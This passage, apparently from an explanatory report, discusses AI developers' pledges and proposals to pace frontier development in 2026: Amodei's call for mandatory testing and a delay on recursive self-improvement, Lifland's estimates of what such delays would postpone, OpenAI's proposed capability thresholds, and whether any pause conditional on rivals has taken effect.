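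Apart from Altman's pledge to match the commitment on evaluators, the chief executives' agreement was cheap talk, since a reckless company could have endorsed the essay as easily as a careful one. Mark Zuckerberg's refusal was more informative, because he had little to gain from pretending to oppose a slowdown that his rivals might have carried out without him. Homeland Security Newswire doubts that commercial rivals will restrain themselves, and compares them with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

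In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei moved from agreement among companies to law. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better ones), and broader rules for pacing the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Such a legal rule would bind every company under American jurisdiction, so none would have to guess whether the others were keeping a promise.

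The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, put the delay first, but Lifland's estimates suggest that the waiting period could matter much more. His group projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if it applied the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The group expected only two or three days from the pretraining delay, during which other research continued. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, but they show why a rival deciding whether to match a pause should ask what the pause slows.

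Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This is a conditional pause between states, and like Irving's for a company, it starts with stopping.

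Brivael Le Pogam, the AI entrepreneur who thought strict rules would shut out newcomers, also criticized Amodei for trusting the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei's essay spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could stop it. His complaint raises the unitary-actor problem for governments too. A regulator has staff, budgets and political masters, and its threat to block a model is only as credible as the willingness of those staff and politicians to carry it out.

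Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's response, which proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to test whether people can still monitor the model. It argued that shared standards are necessary so that cautious companies do not fall behind. One would expect this argument from a company in an assurance game. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than rely on proving a model safe, so supporters of pacing do not yet agree on what to limit.

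OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models over time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, Webtekno reports. Outsiders can't check the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, did not propose any way to enforce the limits.

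OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this. The promise is conditional on risk, as judged by OpenAI, and does not oblige the company to stop when a rival stops.

### Whether any rival-conditional promise has taken effect

As far as the public record shows, no company's promise to pause if its rivals did had been triggered by early December 2026. The companies that paused in 2026 all based those decisions on their own tests, incidents or standards, and none cited an obligation to match a competitor.

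Anthropic's statement of June 2026 may be the closest a leading developer has come to a conditional promise to pause, but people disagree about what it meant. Tech Trenches describes it as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company only wanted people to discuss an option it was unlikely ever to take. If it was a promise, its condition was not met, because Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown and there is no sign that Google stopped. When asked at Davos, Hassabis expressed support for a joint pause but did not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

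A developer's promise to pause if every rival does will remain untested as long as one large developer refuses to stop. The promise could be tested much sooner if it depended on only two named competitors and each pause had a public start and end.
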